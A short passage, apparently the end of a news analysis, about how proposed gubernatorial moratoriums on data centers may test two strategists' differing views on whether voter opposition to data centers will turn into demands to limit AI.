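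Incoming governors have proposed moratoriums that could test some of these arguments. If opposition to data centers fades once companies agree to pay for their own power, Leicht's fear of relying on other people's grievances will look justified. McCoy's approach will look better if the same voters go on to demand limits on AI itself.
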